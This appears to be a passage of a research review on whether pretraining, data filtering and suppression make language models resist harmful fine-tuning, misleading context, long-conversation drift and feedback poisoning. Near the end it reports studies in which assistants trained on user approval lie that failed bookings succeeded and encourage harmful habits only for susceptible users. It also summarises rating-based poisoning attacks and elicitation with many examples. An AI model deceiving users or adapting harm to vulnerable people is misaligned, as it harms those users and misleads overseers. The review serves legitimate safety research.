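Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. The later rows are harder to interpret because each one adds more safety text and also changes its content.

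The main experiments in *Safety Pretraining* did not include harmful fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) later ran such attacks on variants of one of its filtered models. These variants were not consistently more resistant than models pretrained on unfiltered text.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in the pretraining data of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model acting as an AI assistant might draw on them. The team used other models to write millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. In one set the AI chooses the aligned action, often after considering the misaligned one, and in the other set it chooses the misaligned action.

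They added one set or the other to pretraining, where it made up about 1% of the text. In some runs they added documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end. They also trained a model on text from which they had removed nearly all discussion of AI. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when given two options, in scenarios like those in the documents.

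| Change to the data | Tokens added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| AI discussion removed | 0 | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned documents at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
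| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, and much of it remained after post-training on 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. The effect also extended to textbook scenarios that none of the documents covered. In these scenarios, the model trained on aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 9.6% of the time after post-training, compared with 29.2% for the model trained on unaltered data. Such differences remained after the long run of harmless fine-tuning described earlier.

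Oddly, post-training made the models trained on aligned documents behave somewhat worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data in post-training, which dealt mostly with misuse by people and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by an AI. It is also odd that the model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up behaving better than the one trained on unaltered data. Training on a lot of bad behaviour may lead a model to represent it more clearly, which could make it easier for post-training to suppress. If so, the values in early training text do not simply carry over to the finished model.

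Tice and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning by using LoRA to train four of their post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. One model had been pretrained on unaltered text, one on text without AI discussion, one with aligned documents throughout, and one with misaligned documents throughout. All four became broadly misaligned after training on any of the three datasets. In one answer, the model pretrained with aligned documents recommended absolute censorship as a way to rule the world. No kind of pretraining consistently did better than the others.

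This is the most direct evidence on whether good values in pretraining protect a model from later corruption, and it suggests they don't. The evidence is limited because the models were small by current standards and each kind of pretraining was run only once. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits did limit the spread of misalignment, so the way a model learns its values may matter, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether that explains the different results.

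### Early placement or more data?

Safety pretraining may work because of what the added text contains or how much of it there is, rather than because it comes early in training. Content clearly matters, because misaligned choices fell much less when Tice and colleagues added fiction about kind and reliable AI characters instead of documents about specific decisions. One version of the fiction consisted of public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero an AI companion. It supplied about 880 million tokens, but many of them covered plot and scenery, and its situations were less like the test questions.

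In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They introduced this safety data at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Until it was introduced, the models trained only on safe web text.

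With ordinary decoding, the safest base models were those whose safety data began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. The model that read only safe text throughout was the least safe, as in the experiment by Maini and colleagues. The ordering was similar after post-training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model whose safety data began at 20% did best. With SafeBeam, however, including safety data from the start gave the best results at all three stages, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.

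Models that started earlier also read more safety data. The model that started at once read the altered mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started 60% of the way through pretraining read it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. With ordinary decoding, the model that started at 20% did better than the one that started at once, though it had read a fifth less of the altered mixture, so quantity can't be the only thing that matters. But timing and quantity changed together in every run, so the experiment doesn't show how much timing matters by itself. The error ranges also seem to reflect repeated sampling from the same models, and a second pretraining run might have changed the models' ranking.

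An earlier start consistently made it easier for a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless text using a model's activations, especially if the model was trained with warning tags. These models were still not the safest under ordinary decoding. Evidently, a model's activations can distinguish harmful text even when the model doesn't act on that distinction, as when fine-tuned models comply with requests that their activations still mark as harmful. Sam and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning.

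The experiment by Tice and colleagues separates timing from quantity better, because two of their models were trained on the same 500 million tokens of aligned documents at different times. The model trained on them at the very end made misaligned choices less often than the one trained on them during midtraining, both before post-training (0.9% against 6.0%) and after it (15.2% against 24.2%). It also came within about two percentage points of the model trained on eleven times as much aligned text spread over the whole of pretraining.

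So there is little evidence that values have to be taught early, and some evidence that teaching them later works better. The comparison isn't perfect, because aligned documents made up half of the text in the final stage and only about 1% in midtraining, so concentration may have helped as much as timing. The result is still encouraging for developers, because adding a short stage to an existing base model costs far less than pretraining a new one.

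### Leaving knowledge out

Removing harmful text made models worse at refusing, but it can work well for keeping a model ignorant of a particular subject. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked some of these and returned the harmless ones to the data. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 10% of the total.

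The team tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology and laboratory methods that relate to biological weapons but are fairly harmless in themselves. Some were ordinary multiple-choice questions. In the others, the model saw no list of options, and the team compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Filtered models scored no better than chance on this second kind, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

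The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that trains a model to scramble its activations when it deals with the forbidden subject. Filtering resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as safeguards of this kind. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

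O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is still not many. Someone who can run 100 steps can usually run many more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data, since the datasets and tests behind their own experiment cost more than $200,000 to make. They also used a single learning rate for the attacks, and an attacker who tried several might have needed fewer steps. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model also lasted longer than hardened ones, which partly addresses this limitation.

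Filtering whole documents can discard useful text, because a page may contain only a few dangerous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead. This kept more of the wanted abilities for the same reduction in unwanted ones, and the advantage over document filtering grew with model size. Token filtering also remained effective under hostile fine-tuning. The paper still recommends combining it with later safeguards, partly because its classifier detects text on a related subject, which is not quite the same as text that would make a model more dangerous.

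### Training against the missing knowledge

A filtered model has no medical or biological training to overcome, but it has also had no training that would make those subjects hard to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add some. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and pretrained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web text. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and they removed the top 20%, measured in tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, in the direction that makes the model predict them worse:

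new weights = old weights + c × learning rate × gradient

This is the ordinary update with its sign reversed. The constant c sets the strength of the suppression, and c was 5 in the three smaller models and 3 in the largest.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical research papers from PubMed. They counted how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed before it could predict held-out papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text could. For each model, they used the learning rate that required the fewest tokens. They made the same measurement for token filtering and for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Their unlearning method pushes a filtered model's activations on medical text towards a random pattern while keeping its activations on other text the same.

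| Parameters | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

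In the largest model, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens with DETER, more than 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Unlearning after pretraining raised the number of tokens needed by a factor of only 1.47. DETER's advantage grew with each increase in model size, even though the largest model had the weakest suppression.

The amount of text needed is still small. At 500 tokens per document, 2.09 million tokens is about 4,200 documents. That is only 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining data, compared with about 0.017% for the smallest model, so resistance grew more slowly than the pretraining data. The ratio grew partly because the filtered models needed slightly less text as they got bigger, with the amount falling from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens.

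### Why the two filtering results differ so much

Filtering withstood hundreds of millions of tokens of fine-tuning in one experiment and about 100,000 in the other. The results probably differ mainly because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted medical papers. A model can get better at predicting papers by learning their style and common phrases, without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's attackers had to match an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned on PubMed, so some of their improvement may have come from learning style and phrasing.

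Glarou and Jaggi also measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers on medical exam questions. They continued the attack on their two largest models until the attack data equaled 0.08% of the pretraining data, or about 16 million tokens for the largest model. Even then, the models with suppression gave correct answers lower probabilities than those with filtering alone. But the models with token filtering did about as badly on these questions as the ones with suppression. The large advantage in predicting text may therefore overstate how much longer DETER keeps a model from using medical knowledge.

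A model can also seem to know very little about a subject and still be easy to teach. Optimisers such as Adam store running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi trained two 113-million-parameter models, sharing these averages between ordinary training and suppression in one and keeping them separate in the other. Sharing them made the model far worse at predicting medical papers before any attack, raising its loss by 10.99 rather than 0.47. Yet the attack took almost the same amount of text in both cases, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as with filtering alone. Sharing the averages also severely damaged the model's predictions of biology text, so a developer who tested only medical knowledge at release would have chosen the worse version.

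The version with separate averages also has side effects. In the largest model, general text prediction hardly changed, but the loss on biology questions rose by 0.59 compared with the unfiltered model. Filtering alone accounted for 0.44 of that increase, because medical and biological text overlap.

DETER also adds some evidence on when to start suppression. Glarou and Jaggi started it at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% or after 60%, keeping the number of suppression steps the same and adjusting the strength so that general performance stayed about equal. In the 224-million-parameter model, the attacker needed 4.07 times as much text as with filtering alone when suppression started at the beginning, and 6.78 times as much when it started at 60%. In the 521-million-parameter model, the figures were 13.53 and 16.01. Starting late gave more resistance, although it did more damage to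 performance on biology in both models. As with the aligned documents, starting early gave no special protection.

Glarou and Jaggi studied medical knowledge in small models, and they say that their results do not establish that the trend continues in larger models or in genuinely hazardous subjects. They pretrained each model with a single seed.

### What the attacker has to supply

Filtering protects a model by leaving out knowledge that an attacker would then have to supply. This is nearly the opposite of the hope that a rich base of knowledge and values would make a model harder to corrupt. Suppose a model knows a dangerous subject but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting its answer by complying. By the measure used earlier for compression, an attacker has to add about 10 bits of information to make that opening nearly certain, because the rest of the answer is already in the weights.

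Now suppose the model has never learned the subject, which consists of 1,000 separate facts, and gives the right answer to each a probability of 1 in 1,000. The attacker must supply about 10 bits per fact, or about 10,000 bits in total. Real facts are connected, so a model could work out some from others and the true figure would be lower. But the attacker would still need to find or write text containing the facts, whereas examples of compliance are easy to produce.

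This may be why removing harmful text had such different effects in the two kinds of experiment. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model needs to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, so filtering can backfire when developers want to change a disposition, such as willingness to help with harmful requests. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and a model does not need it to behave well. On this view, a developer would filter out technical detail about weapons but keep text that explains why people should not build them.

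General ability still helps the attacker. A model that reads well and knows related subjects should need less text to learn the missing one, as happened with computer code in the transfer experiments. Filtering also became slightly easier to undo as models grew, but the change is too small to be strong evidence. A gap in knowledge may also make it easier to implant false claims about the missing subject.

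An attacker can sometimes supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, because they could read the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. But none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models before giving them the abstracts. An agent that can search the web could find such text by itself, so filtering protects best against the use of knowledge that is hard to find in public.

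## How easily do conversations and user feedback shift a model?

A few lines of text in a conversation can change a model's answers, and more capable models have not consistently been better at resisting this. The change normally ends with the conversation, but it can last longer if the product saves notes for later conversations, and it can reach other users if the developer trains on the conversation or on users' ratings.

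### Examples against the prior

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. If the examples contradict what the model learned in pretraining, its answers show which has more influence.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested how far examples in a prompt can shift a model's answers. They used simple classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained 16 examples of each class, with some or all of the labels swapped. The researchers scored answers against the correct labels, so when every label was swapped, a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero. In that condition, the average score of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's largest models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores fell only slightly.

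The small models probably kept to their priors partly because they learned little from the examples, and not necessarily because their priors were stronger. When the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones.

Training models to follow instructions made them rely more on their priors. With all labels swapped, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. The tuned versions were better at learning the meaningless labels, so they had not become worse at learning from examples in general.

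Pretraining still has some influence on models that learn from swapped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually learned swapped labels significantly less well than normal ones, even when the researchers put as many examples in the prompt as would fit.

### A law for the number of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the effect of examples with a formula based on Bayes' rule. If a prompt contains N examples of some behaviour, the log-odds that the model continues it are

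b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence from each one. The constant α discounts later examples. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount.

Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the behaviour, so b is −6.9. With invented values of 1 for γ and 0.5 for α, the formula gives:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the behaviour |
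|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 25 | 13% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 100 | 96% |

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when N passes (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which here is 6.9², or about 48. If the starting chance were one in a million, it would take about 191 examples, so a behaviour that starts out a thousand times less likely needs only four times as many. As with gradient descent in the one-logit model, a very strong prior adds fairly little resistance.

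Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by showing Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers in a particular voice, such as a narcissist's, then asking whether it would make various statements. They also shifted the model's activations directly, which worked like a change in b. The formula's predictions for settings left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. However, the formula describes average behaviour, and the models they tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

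Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues had earlier fitted a related law to Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters (*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, 2024). Curves with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well, so the results do not prove that models follow Bayes' rule. But the law is useful for studying post-training because it has separate terms for a model's prior and for what the model has learned about each behaviour.

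Arora and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but the behaviour still became likely after enough examples. In the formula above, post-training had made b more negative but had not changed γ much. Among tiny models trained on artificial data, the larger ones needed more fine-tuning to shift their priors. This is some evidence that size helps a model keep its earlier behaviour, but the largest of these models had only 114 million parameters.

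### False statements in supplied text

A model may also have to choose between a fact it knows and a document that contradicts it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, along with documents that often contained an altered answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer in two situations.

| Model | Model was right, document was wrong | Model was wrong, document was right |
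|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus accepted correct documents as readily as GPT-4o did, but accepted false ones only about half as often, so its resistance was not just a general reluctance to use documents. But the standard prompt told the models to use the supplied text, so they may have given some of the false answers because they were following that instruction.

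Confidence protected the models to some extent. For every ten-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, the chance that it adopted the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models also adopted wildly wrong figures less often than slightly wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues then used confidence to choose between the answers each model gave with and without the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of cases in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

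A strong prior can cause errors even when no one supplies false information. In one example from *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 8B decoded a cipher letter by letter and correctly found the letters of "infidel", but then answered "infield". Telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge greatly improved its scores on some tasks of this kind.

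Newer models still adopt false statements in their prompts. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on psychology, economics and health questions that all five could reliably answer. When the prompt included a well-written text supporting a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in most cases. They did so less often on an older test with blatantly false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the correct answer most often.

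Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the text conflicted with what the model had learned. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers to the user. In a second experiment with realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Plausible claims were also easier to implant through training, so in both settings models are most vulnerable to the errors that a user is least likely to catch.

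Distraction may explain some of the lost accuracy. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a false statement in the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell, but by less, when the statement was true, and even when it was the model's own earlier answer.

### Does size help against false text?

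Larger models seem better at rejecting a false claim but also more likely to follow a misleading pattern. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied two older families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were four times as resistant to false claims as the smallest, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary tokens from the prompt.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 base models were better at learning from ordinary examples but worse at resisting misleading prompts, mainly because of the examples in those prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a far more capable model, scored only 13.56% on the same test. These results fit the experiment with swapped labels, where the larger models also followed the examples.

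A larger model may be better at resisting a false statement in the prompt because it has more knowledge to check the statement against, but it may also be more easily misled by false examples because it is better at working out what they have in common.

### Drift over long conversations

A model may have no stored fact to protect it on moral and political questions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after having them debate another model or read long political texts. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a view. The table shows how often the models' positions changed.

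| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Grok 4, which was tested only in the reading and research tests, changed its stated view 27.2% of the time after reading. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, stated views mostly changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test of a model's opinions could therefore miss later changes in its actions.

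These figures do not measure corruption directly, because some of GPT-5's changes may have been improvements. The debates covered moral dilemmas and risky requests on which the two models had disagreed, and Claude sometimes persuaded GPT-5 that a request was harmful. Some answers would presumably also have changed if the models had simply been asked again.

According to Geng and colleagues, the two open models changed little after reading because they have a limited ability to learn from long texts. If so, they resemble the small models in the label experiment, which were steady partly because they learned less. It is less clear what in the texts caused the drift. Removing the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce it, so a text's general tone or framing may matter as well as its arguments.

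Models also change their positions during conversations with users. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the model kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of 289 five-turn conversations. In 26.6%, it took no side or refused to answer at first, then agreed with the claim under discussion by the end.

Conversation can shift a model's character as well as its opinions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 moved significantly away from its assigned character within eight rounds of conversation with itself. Researchers later found a direction in models' activations that tracks this drift. The drift was greatest in conversations about the model's own nature or with vulnerable users.

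### Poisoning through user ratings

When a developer trains a model on its conversations with users, one user can affect how it responds to everyone. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users got it to post racist messages. However, Tay lacked the strong pretrained base that modern chatbots have, and some of its worst posts just repeated what users told it to say.

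Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single user could plant false information in a modern model just by prompting it and rating its answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which the attacker had prompted and rated. Before training, the model chose false claims about an invented animal 5% of the time in a multiple-choice test. Afterwards, it chose them 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's prompts. Its general knowledge score hardly changed.

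Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial headlines 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that most ordinary feedback concerns unrelated subjects, so it does not counteract the false claim. Unrelated clean data also failed to weaken the backdoors in earlier experiments.

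The model's earlier knowledge seemed to give more protection when it answered in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned ratings among 5,000, it mostly returned to what it had learned in pretraining when asked about the invented animals or the news. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was much easier to induce, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after 200 poisoned ratings. The model already knew how to write such code, so the ratings only had to make it more common.

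The prior was only one of the obstacles to the attack. When Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write the training examples directly, 200 examples were enough to make 93% of the model's open-ended answers about the invented animals false. The weaker attack, which was restricted to ratings, had to use contrived prompts, and what the model learned from them carried over poorly to ordinary questions. Restricting users to ratings may therefore have protected the model more than its pretraining did. The training method also mattered, since a second method had a success rate of only about 11% in multiple choice.

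### When the users mean no harm

Training on feedback can also corrupt a model when no user is attacking it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took assistants that had already been through safety training and trained them further to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for support with harmful habits, and some of them rewarded encouragement. In another, the assistant tried to book a trip but the tool failed, and users gave lower ratings when it admitted this. Within a few rounds of training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was encouraging the harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

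The model could also learn to treat users differently. When only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to do so with them while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor triggered by signs that a user is susceptible. Good feedback from other users did not prevent it, because the model could get the most approval by adapting to each kind of user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

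Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They improved the model's scores on standard tests, though, which could mislead a developer. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The same problems appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so size offered no clear protection within that range. All the users were simulated, and real people might reward such behaviour less often. However, the experiment with 2% of users suggests that a small minority could be enough to produce it.

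There is little evidence yet on how released models change when they keep learning from users. The training runs by Williams and colleagues come close to this situation, because each round used conversations with the latest version of the model. The harmful behaviour grew more extreme from round to round. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when learning from feedback during use improves a small language model and when it makes the model worse.
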